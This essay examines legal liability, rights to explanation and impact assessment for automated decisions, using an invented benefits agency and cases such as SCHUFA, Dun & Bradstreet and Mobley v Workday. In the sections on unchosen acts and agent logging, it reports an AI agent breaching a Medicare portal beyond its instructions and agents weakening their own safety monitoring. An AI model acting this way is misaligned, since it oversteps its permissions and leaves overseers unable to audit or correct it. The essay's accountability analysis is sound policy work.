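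Attributing the decision to the agency does little to help a claimant whose benefit it has refused, because the agency never denied that the refusal was its own. She needs to show that the refusal was wrong.

### Paying without proof of fault

The law can make someone pay for harm even when nobody was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

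An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose an insulin pump's software learns from a patient's readings and, after a year, gives him a dangerous dose. He doesn't have to show which engineer made a mistake, or that anyone did. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability merely because the pump was safe when it left the factory.

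The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely.

One of the manufacturer's defences resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is harder than proving that its own engineers didn't know. Researchers have known for years that systems which retrain themselves can drift, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that drift in general was undiscoverable. Member states can also exclude the defence in some circumstances. Still, in the rare case where nobody could have discovered the defect, even liability without fault may leave the loss with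 the victim.

The directive's main weakness for people subject to automated decisions is the kind of harm it covers. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability on their own, though they are the usual results when a system wrongly refuses a benefit, a loan or a job. None of the agency's 2,000 claimants could use the directive to recover the support they should have received. A claimant who became clinically depressed after a refusal might try to claim for her illness, but she would have to show that the software was unsafe and had caused it. Her claim would be against the developer.

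A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. It dealt with claims that depend on fault, such as one by a job applicant whom a recruitment system had discriminated against. The applicant would still have had to prove that someone broke a duty, for instance by training the system on unsuitable data. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

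The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in fault-based cases must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules, which often require them to prove what happened inside a system they can't inspect. Oddly, someone may have an easier claim when a faulty AI system breaks his private laptop than when one wrongly denies him a career.

### Reaching the supplier

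Organisations that use AI systems often buy them from companies that know far more about how the systems work. A duty that applies only to the user can miss the people who made the important choices.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR sometimes applies to suppliers. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise a customer might have had no one to turn to, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision.

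An American court is considering a similar question about recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, rather than the employers.

Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. American anti-discrimination law covers agents to whom an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than only applying criteria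 that employers had set. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet supplier wouldn't be an agent, because the employer still makes the choice.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be enormous, because Workday had told the court that customers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the case shows why an applicant might prefer to sue the supplier. A pattern across employers might be visible only at Workday. Without a claim against Workday, Mobley would have had to sue more than a hundred employers, each of which had rejected him once and could say that one rejection proves nothing.

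His age claim also doesn't require showing that Workday wanted to exclude older people. Under the disparate impact rule, it can be enough that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The rule suits cases about AI systems, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that the law gives developers "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

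Companies usually pass liability to one another through their contracts. Suppose the benefits agency paid £2 million for its system under a contract that limits the developer's liability to that price. If the system's 2,000 wrong refusals cost claimants £10 million, they can recover the full amount from the agency, but the agency can recover at most £2 million from the developer, even if the developer caused the whole problem. Taxpayers bear the other £8 million. The limit also gives the developer less reason to prevent further wrong refusals.

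But the committee's principle can also make the agency responsible instead of the developer. A company that sells a general language model can't know that one agency's form has no space to describe bad days. If the developer has also warned the director about variable conditions, the agency is best placed to prevent the harm. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for testing the system and disclosing its weaknesses, and the agency for what it does with that knowledge.

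Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers. The committee also wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. Meanwhile, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists liability and redress among ten gaps.

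### When nobody chose the act

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

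Assume nobody at OpenAI and no customer told the agent to enter the portal. A rule like Article 22 wouldn't apply, because the agent made no decision about any patient. Product liability wouldn't help much even if Australia had the EU's directive, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count as damage.

Attributing the agent's acts to a company works better. If OpenAI was running the agent, it was both developer and deployer, and it had no one to pass the responsibility to. If a customer was running it, a rule like California's would stop both OpenAI and the customer from blaming the agent's autonomy, though each could still blame the other. But attributing an act to a company doesn't establish intent. Breaking into a computer system is generally a crime only if someone meant to do it or knew they had no permission, and the assumption here is that no person did. A civil claim would face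 a different problem, since patients who lost little or nothing would have little to claim.

The responsibility gap therefore looks fairly small. OpenAI knew that agents can exceed their instructions, so on the view that people answer for the risks they take, it has to answer for this one. Whether it also deserves blame depends on what precautions it took. The accountability gap was larger. For about three months the Australian government couldn't question anyone about the breach because it didn't know about it. A duty to report incidents would have changed that, but a rule about who pays would not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a reporting duty among the gaps in the UK.

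Even a company that reports promptly and accepts responsibility may be unable to explain what happened. In October 2026 OpenAI described two other cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

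### Why compensation can arrive without reasons

To award compensation, a court needs a harm, a defendant and a legal ground for making the defendant pay. Nobody has to have had a reason for the decision that caused the harm. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt won without learning why the chatbot had invented a refund policy.

Compensation is worth the same to a victim whoever pays it. An insurer can pay on behalf of a driver, taxpayers on behalf of an agency, and a fund on behalf of a company that no longer exists. But only someone who considered a particular claim can give a reason for refusing it. If nobody considered it, a court can order the agency to have a person decide again and explain the new decision, but it can't obtain the reasons for the first one.

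Liability without fault may even make an explanation less likely. It is quicker and cheaper for victims because the parties needn't argue about who did what, but that argument often brings out the facts. Settlements can have the same effect. The first one over Robodebt came before the royal commission had uncovered what officials knew. Lawsuits that go ahead can reveal more, because a court may order a company to hand over its tests and internal emails. These would tell the claimant much more than most refusal letters do about how the system works and who approved it.

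Königs holds that little is wrong once a careful agency has paid the claimant. This is more convincing for a single accident than for a decision the agency will make again. Suppose the claimant receives £5,000 for last year's wrong refusal, but nobody tells her that the form left out the days she spends in bed. When her award comes up for renewal, she will fill in the same form and may be wrongly refused again.

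## What does a person need in order to get an answer?

Since Aristotle, philosophers writing about responsibility have usually focused on the person who acts, asking whether she controlled what she did and knew what she was doing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) also considers the person affected by the action, whom he calls the responsibility patient.

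### Why anyone owes her an explanation

Coeckelbergh gives two reasons why people who use an AI system should be able to explain its decisions. For example, a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the software reached it doesn't fully know what she is doing. The defendant may also fairly ask "Why?" because the decision affects him.

A claimant who loses her support has just as much reason to ask why, even if the director of the benefits agency could neither predict nor prevent the refusal. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems can't be responsible themselves, so the answer has to come from the people who build or use them. If the claimant is too ill to ask, someone else can ask for her.

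Being affected by a decision isn't enough to entitle someone to an answer, though. A café loses trade when the company next door moves away, but the company doesn't owe the café's owner an explanation. The claimant has a stronger case because the agency has a duty to pay everyone who qualifies, and she can't take her claim anywhere else.

Coeckelbergh asks for an explanation that covers what the person wants to know, rather than a complete account of how the software works. People explain decisions to each other this way and seldom give the full causal history. He suggests asking the people a system may affect what they want to know. He values technical methods for explaining AI because they help a person at the agency to answer. He also asks whether society should allow automation at all where decisions come so fast that the question "always comes too late".

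### Six kinds of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of its joint guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six kinds of explanation. Each answers a different question that someone whose claim was refused might ask.

| Kind of explanation | The claimant's question | What the agency could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did you refuse me? | The rule, and the fact about her that decided the matter |
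| Responsibility | Who runs this system, and who can look at my claim again? | The developer's name, who is in charge at the agency, and how to reach the review team |
| Data | What information about me did you use? | The assessment form, and nothing from her doctor |
| Fairness | Did you treat me worse than other people? | Refusal rates for people with and without variable conditions |
| Safety and performance | How often does the system get claims like mine wrong? | Its error rate for each type of condition |
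| Impact | Did you think about what a refusal would do to me? | The effects the agency expected, and how it checks for them |

The ICO divides explanations into those about the process, such as how an organisation tested its system for bias, and those about the outcome of one person's case. An agency could easily describe its process accurately and at length without telling a claimant anything about why it refused her claim.

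The data explanation may be the most useful one for a claimant with multiple sclerosis. She already knows the fact in the rationale, that she walked 200 metres, but she needs the data explanation to learn that the agency had no information about the days she spends in bed. The ICO lists missing information like this among the grounds on which someone might challenge a decision.

The ICO doesn't require organisations to name an individual in the responsibility explanation, as long as people can directly contact the role or team that carries out reviews. It wants that team to include someone who implemented the decision and used the system's output to reach it. This works when the system supports a person's decision. When the decision is automated, no such person exists, and the agency can at most offer someone who will consider the claim for the first time.

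### Two refusal letters

Suppose the agency writes to this claimant and lists the features that its model used:

> Your claim for disability support has not succeeded. Your eligibility score is 0.31, and the score needed is 0.50. Starting score: 0.60. Walking distance 200 metres: −0.24. No walking aid: −0.09. Diagnosis: +0.04.

It could instead give her reasons:

> We have refused your claim for disability support. To qualify, you must be unable to walk 50 metres on most days. At your assessment on 3 March you walked 200 metres, and our computer system treated that as the distance you can usually walk. It had no information about your other days, and no member of staff has looked at your claim. If you can't walk 50 metres on most days, please call Ruth Hallam on the number above before 30 June, or ask someone to call for you. She can change this decision. She will read your file, listen to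 what you tell her and send you her own decision, with reasons, within three weeks. If you still disagree, you can appeal to the tribunal.

The letter with the scores may be accurate and contains more detail about the model, but the claimant can't argue with a score of −0.24. Nobody at the agency has stated that walking 200 metres on one day is a good reason to refuse her, so she has no argument to contest and nobody has to reply to her.

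In the letter with reasons, the agency commits itself to a rule about most days but admits that it has evidence about only one day. The claimant can see what is wrong and what to tell Ruth Hallam. Hallam didn't make the original decision and can't answer for it, but she is answerable for the next one once the claimant calls. Her authority matters more than her name, because the claimant would be no better off if she could only read out the score.

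The letter with reasons is also riskier, because language models sometimes give a clear justification that didn't cause the decision. A claimant would then waste her one telephone call disputing it. Before using such a letter, the agency should change the walking distance in some old claims and check that the results change. It should also keep the scores, which an auditor can use even if the claimant can't.

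### The right to an explanation in EU law

Coeckelbergh wrote in 2019 that the GDPR gave people a right to information about automated decisions but not to an explanation of them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since interpreted the regulation more generously. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, CK, whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, she couldn't afford it.

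CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, the opposite of what it had apparently told the phone company.

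In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already explained enough, although the company had given her nothing further since the judgment. She challenged the refusal in court. That court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to her and, so that she could check them, a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to disclose this much.

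The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so concisely and in plain language, even if the system is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them.

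The judges based this on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to give their point of view and contest the decision. People can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The benefits agency's list of scores would probably not meet that standard.

The CJEU suggested that one way to explain a decision is to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €3,000 more. Such an explanation is brief, hard to fake and useful to someone deciding what to do next. It can also expose a bad reason, for instance if the applicant would have got the loan if she had lived two streets away.

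But it covers only the data the system used. The claimant objects that the form had no space for her bad days, and changing the answers on the form won't reveal a missing question. The agency would also have to tell her what it left out.

The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. A company that considers the information secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that member states cannot settle the question in advance.

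The right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, though under the SCHUFA ruling these can include a supplier's score. The 2025 ruling didn't end CK's case, because the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since CK first won, and the dispute was over a contract that would have cost her €240 over two years.

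Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must rest on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses eligibility for public benefits, scores people's credit or selects job applicants. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

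Article 86 covers decision support too. If an officer refuses a claim because the software marked it "probably ineligible", the claimant can ask what part the software played. But the article doesn't give her a right to have anyone reconsider the claim, so she would need another law for that.

Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. Those rules include the test for which systems count as high-risk, so postponing them could leave Article 86 formally in force with no systems to apply to.

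### The four UK safeguards

A claimant in the United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 86. If the agency makes a significant automated decision about her, the Data (Use and Access) Act requires it to provide four safeguards:

- **Information:** the agency must tell her about the decision.
- **Representations:** she can give her side, for example by describing the days she can't get out of bed.
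- **Human intervention:** she can have a person at the agency look at the decision.
- **Contest:** she can challenge the decision and ask the agency to change it.

The last three depend on the first. A claimant who receives only the scores may use her representations to prove that she uses a walking stick, when the problem is that the system treated one day as typical. The Act requires "information about" the decision, and an agency might argue that a score is information. UK law also includes a right to meaningful information, worded much like the one the CJEU interpreted, but British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's ruling because it came after the UK left the EU.

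None of the four safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In a consultation draft from December 2019, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute argued that organisations should still explain such decisions, because data protection law requires fairness and transparency whoever decides. A claimant can use this to argue for an explanation, but it does not guarantee a review of the decision.

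### How often people contest and win

For years, British government statistics have shown that tribunals rule for the claimant in most of the appeals they hear over Personal Independence Payment, the country's main disability benefit. Only a small minority of decisions reach a tribunal. People took part in the original decisions, so the figures don't measure how automated systems perform, but they do show that a decision can change when someone finally listens to a disabled claimant.

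A high success rate may look like proof that the appeals system works. Suppose that 180 of the invented agency's 2,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, and that another 120 people, whom it was right to refuse, appeal and lose:

share of appeals that succeed = 180 ÷ 300 = 60%

share of wrong refusals put right = 180 ÷ 2,000 = 9%

The director could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of the agency's 50,000 decisions led to an appeal, and this would sound like good news. The other 1,820 people may have been too ill to appeal or believed the letter.

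The agency could find out how much the letter matters by sending half of the refused claimants the scores and the other half the reasons, at random. If the people who received reasons contested more often and won at least as often, the difference would be a measure of how many good claims the other letter had discouraged. (The agency should then write again to everyone who received the scores.)

### Who has the records

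A person who contests a decision also needs someone who can find out how it was made. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence, because the decision may have passed through software from several companies.

Suppose the agency improves its system by having it read doctors' letters as well as the form. A refusal might now come about like this:

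1. On 3 March an assessor who works for a contractor records that the claimant walked 200 metres.
2. On 10 March a language model, which the agency rents from a cloud company, summarises her doctor's letter. The summary leaves out the sentence about the three days a week she spends in bed.
3. The developer's software reads the form and the summary, and scores the claim at 0.31.
4. The agency has set the software to refuse any claim below 0.50, and a template turns the result into a letter.

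The claimant contests the refusal in June. The agency's log contains the form, the doctor's letter and the score, but not the summary. The cloud company had replaced its model with a newer one in April. When the reviewer runs the claim again, the new summary includes the days in bed and the score is 0.58.

The reviewer can now approve the claim, but she can't tell the claimant why the agency refused it in March, because the developer may also have updated its software since then. She also can't work out how many other claimants lost their support because of a bad summary. According to Piernot, business systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result.

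Keeping all of this would cost the agency very little. At two megabytes a claim, 50,000 claims a year would take up 100 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Getting the material from suppliers is harder, because they may regard it as confidential or may not have kept it. The agency has the most power to insist on getting it before it signs the contracts. Fuller records also put claimants at risk, since they contain medical details that could leak, so the agency should delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

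In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation, the ICO considered how to allocate responsibility for data protection between the companies that develop generative AI and those that use it. In January 2026 it published a report on AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the report lists deciding which organisation has which duties among the risks that agents add.

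### What the ICO asked about AI agents

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Its 37-page document sets out how the regulator currently reads the law but doesn't bind anyone (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

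Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted the ICO's requests. Transparency accounts for eight of the 30, more than any other theme. Several of the requests bear directly on whether anyone could reconstruct a refusal. The ICO asked for evidence on:

- logs that record which agent took each action, in a form that reveals any later tampering;
- summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used;
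- how logging can support lawful decisions that involve several stages;
- what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role.

People can reasonably ask whether an agent's log is protected against tampering, since OpenAI reported in October that its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. An agent that can alter its log could remove the evidence a claimant needs, whether or not anyone intended it to.

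The ICO was asking what good practice looks like, and it acknowledged that "policy alone" can't solve many of the problems with agents. Better logs would still leave part of the claimant's question unanswered. Suppose an agent at the benefits agency emails her doctor on 10 March, gets no reply and closes her claim two days later. A reliable log would prove all of that, but the person who wrote the agent's instructions would have to answer whether two days was long enough to wait for a busy doctor.

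## What should be asked before a decision is automated?

An agency that gives a busy doctor two days to reply has made a choice about its claimants, even if nobody noticed. Such choices are easiest to question before the agency signs a contract or trains a model. The ICO's principle for this stage is "reflect on impacts", one of four in its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute. The others are to be transparent, be accountable and consider context.

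### Reflecting on impacts

At the start of a project, the organisation asks and answers questions about its ethical purposes and objectives. It revisits the answers while developing the system and again when putting it into use. It records any unexpected impact and anything it did to reduce the harm. The ICO thinks this will help an organisation explain to people that its system won't harm their wellbeing, for which the ICO lists six aims.

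The director of the invented benefits agency might note at the start that a wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay a carer. During the trial, an officer notices that the system refuses nearly everyone with multiple sclerosis. The agency adds a question about bad days to the form and records both the problem and the change. Two years later, a manager who wants to shorten the form can check the record to see why the question is there.

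The principle goes back to David Leslie's 2019 guide to AI ethics in the public sector, written for The Alan Turing Institute. Leslie proposed four values: respect the dignity of individuals, connect with one another openly and sincerely, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. He meant them partly as a test of whether a project was permissible, before anyone asked how to build it well. In 2021 he and Morgan Briggs restated the principle for children's social care, in a workbook based on the guidance from the ICO and the Institute.

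Leslie's four values don't settle much by themselves. Paying claimants sooner is a way of caring for them, but if the agency saves the time by dropping interviews, it loses some of its connection with them. The values help the director notice that loss, but she still has to decide whether faster payment is worth it.

The guidance is still under review. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, presents it as good practice, not a statutory code. The regulator's planned code on AI and automated decisions probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Skipping the ICO's questions isn't unlawful in itself, but data protection law separately requires an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data.

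### Six questions for the agency

Suppose the director is thinking of replacing her hundred officers. Before she talks to any developer, she could ask:

1. Whose purpose would the system serve?
2. Does the target it works towards match that purpose?
3. What do the officers do that the system wouldn't?
4. Who gains, and who bears the mistakes?
5. Whom has the agency consulted, and what could they change?
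6. What finding would stop the project?

The order matters, because she can't say who bears the mistakes until she has decided what counts as one.

The minister may want to spend less, the agency may want a shorter queue, and claimants want the support they qualify for. All of them could agree to "a better service", so that phrase is too vague to define the system's purpose. The director needs a statement specific enough that two developers would build roughly the same system from it.

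"Process claims faster" is specific enough. The agency would measure the average number of days from claim to decision, and the developer would build a system that decides every claim the day after it arrives. The system wouldn't write to doctors, because doctors take weeks to reply.

"Get support to those entitled to it" leads to a different system. Suppose the files show that 30,000 of the 50,000 claimants plainly qualify. The system approves those the next day and refuses nobody. It passes the other 20,000 claims to officers, who telephone claimants, write to doctors and take 40 days on average:

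average wait = (30,000 × 1 + 20,000 × 40) ÷ 50,000 = 16.6 days

If each of those claims takes an officer 3.2 hours, as before, the agency needs 40 officers. If they still get 4% of their claims wrong, they make 800 mistakes.

| | Process claims faster | Get support to those entitled |
|---|---|---|
| What the system decides alone | All 50,000 claims | 30,000 approvals |
| What happens when evidence is missing | The system decides without it | An officer asks for it |
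| Average wait | 1 day | 16.6 days |
| Officers needed | None | 40 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | At most 800, if the system's approvals are right |

The second system is almost 17 times worse by the first agency's measure, but neither developer has made a mistake. The second system also has drawbacks. People with complicated claims wait longest, and a misleading file could lead to a wrong approval, so officers should check a sample. But it still needs 60 fewer officers. The choice of purpose also affects people who qualify but have never applied. An agency that wants support to reach them would look for them, while one that wants a short queue has a reason not to.

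An organisation with a good purpose can still measure the wrong thing. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, distinguish the construct, which is what an organisation wants to know, from the target variable, which is what it measures instead. For example, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who gets arrested, which depends partly on where the police patrol. Similarly, the agency wants to know how far a claimant can walk on most days but measures how far she walked on one day.

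The agency should watch its officers at work to find out what human judgement it would lose, because the manual won't mention everything they do. An officer may remember that a claimant who hasn't replied was in hospital last winter, and telephone the claimant's sister. The officer may also refuse people because they look well, and losing that habit would do no harm. The agency could ask each officer for ten recent claims in which they changed their mind after first reading the form, and look at what led to each change.

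The costs and benefits of automation may appear in different people's accounts. Suppose each officer costs the agency £40,000 a year, so that replacing all hundred saves £4 million. Suppose also that the officers used to make as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals, so that their mistakes roughly cancelled out in the budget. The system's mistakes are all refusals, each worth £5,000 to the claimant:

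apparent saving = £4 million + 2,000 × £5,000 = £14 million

Most of the apparent saving is money the agency owes to disabled people. A director who looks only at her budget would think the faulty system more than three times as good as one that made no such mistakes.

Anyone with multiple sclerosis who saw the form would ask where to write about her bad days. But a general consultation might not reach her. If one claimant in twenty has a variable condition and the agency consults 20 claimants chosen at random, the chance that none of them has one is

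0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The agency should therefore specifically invite people with variable conditions to the consultation while it can still change the form. If it publishes what they said and what it changed as a result, others can judge whether it took the consultation seriously.

The director should write down what would stop the project before the first test, because once the agency has paid a developer, almost any result will seem good enough to somebody. She might decide to abandon the system if it wrongly refuses more than 8% of claimants with any one diagnosis, which is twice the officers' overall error rate. In the invented case, it wrongly refuses 80% of claimants with variable conditions. Someone who isn't in charge of the project should have the power to enforce the limit. If the director can't think of any finding that would stop the project, she has already decided to go ahead, and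 the other five questions can affect only the details.

### Decisions that perhaps shouldn't be automated

One question is whether to automate the decision at all. Wang and colleagues argue that the answer should usually be no for what they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction.

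Three versions of the agency's software show what the definition covers. The first applies a points table written by officials. The second learns from the officers' past decisions and imitates them. The third predicts who will be back at work within a year and refuses those people. Only the third is predictive optimization. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude rule-based welfare eligibility from their argument, though they don't say that every such system is legitimate.

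"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of systems that make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do. It selected eight that were still in use and had serious effects, including COMPAS, which scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and systems for screening job applicants and lending money. It tested seven objections against each of the eight and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case.

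A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out and offer him extra tutoring, which won't help if he's leaving because he is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. If a court sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail can make him more likely to do so.

Training data can also mislead because people were already acting on the risk when the data were collected. One hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. Their readmission rate was lower because doctors had tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that treated them as low-risk because of the prediction would have removed the care that kept them safe.

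Another objection is that people's lives are hard to predict by any method. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. They also argue that people change their behaviour to suit a predictor. In their invented example, a state grants driving licences to teenagers according to predicted accident risk, and families move to richer neighbourhoods because an address there lowers the predicted risk. The remaining objections concern mismatched targets, unequal error rates between groups, and appeals, which use up much of the promised saving if an organisation handles them properly.

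Each of these problems might have a technical remedy in a particular case, but the argument is that the remedies remove the advantages that made prediction attractive. For instance, a lender could run experiments to learn how its decisions affect people, but it would have to wait years to see who repaid, and it would no longer have a cheap product that works straight away.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can show how a system avoids the flaws the paper identifies. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, which requires campaigners to show that a system does harm. In the version they published in 2024, their main claim is that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms" because it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. That claim is easier to test than the claim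 of illegitimacy, and it leaves room for a system that does deliver. *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary for general readers, describes a list of 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

### Are people any better?

If a decision isn't automated, a person still has to make it, and may do so worse than a model would. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and that people can decide without stating their goals. In the European Commission's experiment on human oversight, professionals who worked without a model still favoured women and Germans.

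The best-known evidence for this reply is a 2018 study of bail in New York City. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm choosing which defendants to release before trial could have cut missed court appearances by about a quarter without detaining more people than the judges had. If that is right, refusing to use the algorithm also harms people, including defendants whom judges detained unnecessarily. Judges deciding bail also make predictions, so objecting to prediction isn't a reason to prefer a judge who predicts less accurately.

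This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real algorithm with an ideal official. It is weaker against Wang and colleagues, because they also consider alternatives to prediction. For example, a court could help more defendants turn up for their hearings, while a bail algorithm can only sort them into those to release and those to detain. Wang and colleagues also report that, across a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that officials can work out by hand is about as accurate as a machine-learning model. An organisation unhappy with its officials' judgement therefore has more options than keeping it or buying a predictor.

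Kleinberg and others argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying it won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues later looked for real problems like this and found none where one could choose the best action without knowing its effects. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise treats introducing a predictive system as a policy in itself, to be judged by more than the system's predictive accuracy.

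Disability support raises a different objection to prediction. Whether a claimant qualifies depends on how she lives now. A model that refused her because people like her usually return to work would be answering a question the law didn't ask, and she could hardly dispute it, since she can produce a doctor's letter about her bad days but no evidence about next year. Even an accurate model would be the wrong way to decide her claim. (The tragic choices that Danaher wants to give to machines are different, because there everyone has an equally good case.)

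If a system applies the actual rule, the agency can fairly compare it with officers by having both decide the same past claims. Requiring proof of accuracy only for the system would protect bad officers. But the agency also has to consider what error rates leave out, including who can explain the mistakes and how quickly mistakes by officers and by the system can spread.

### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

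Governments have begun to turn questions like the director's into compulsory forms. An impact assessment is a documented inquiry into whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Under the AI Act, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. So must organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain:

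- how the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and update the assessment when something in it is out of date.

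An agency that did this honestly would have to name people with variable conditions as a group at risk. But Article 27 doesn't require the agency to defend the system's purpose, consult claimants, or say what finding would make it give up the system.

The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's proposal to delay it became law in amendments that came into force on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). It now begins on 2 December 2027 for welfare, credit, recruitment and similar systems. One reason for the delay was that technical standards and guidance were late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states also had not yet appointed supervisors.

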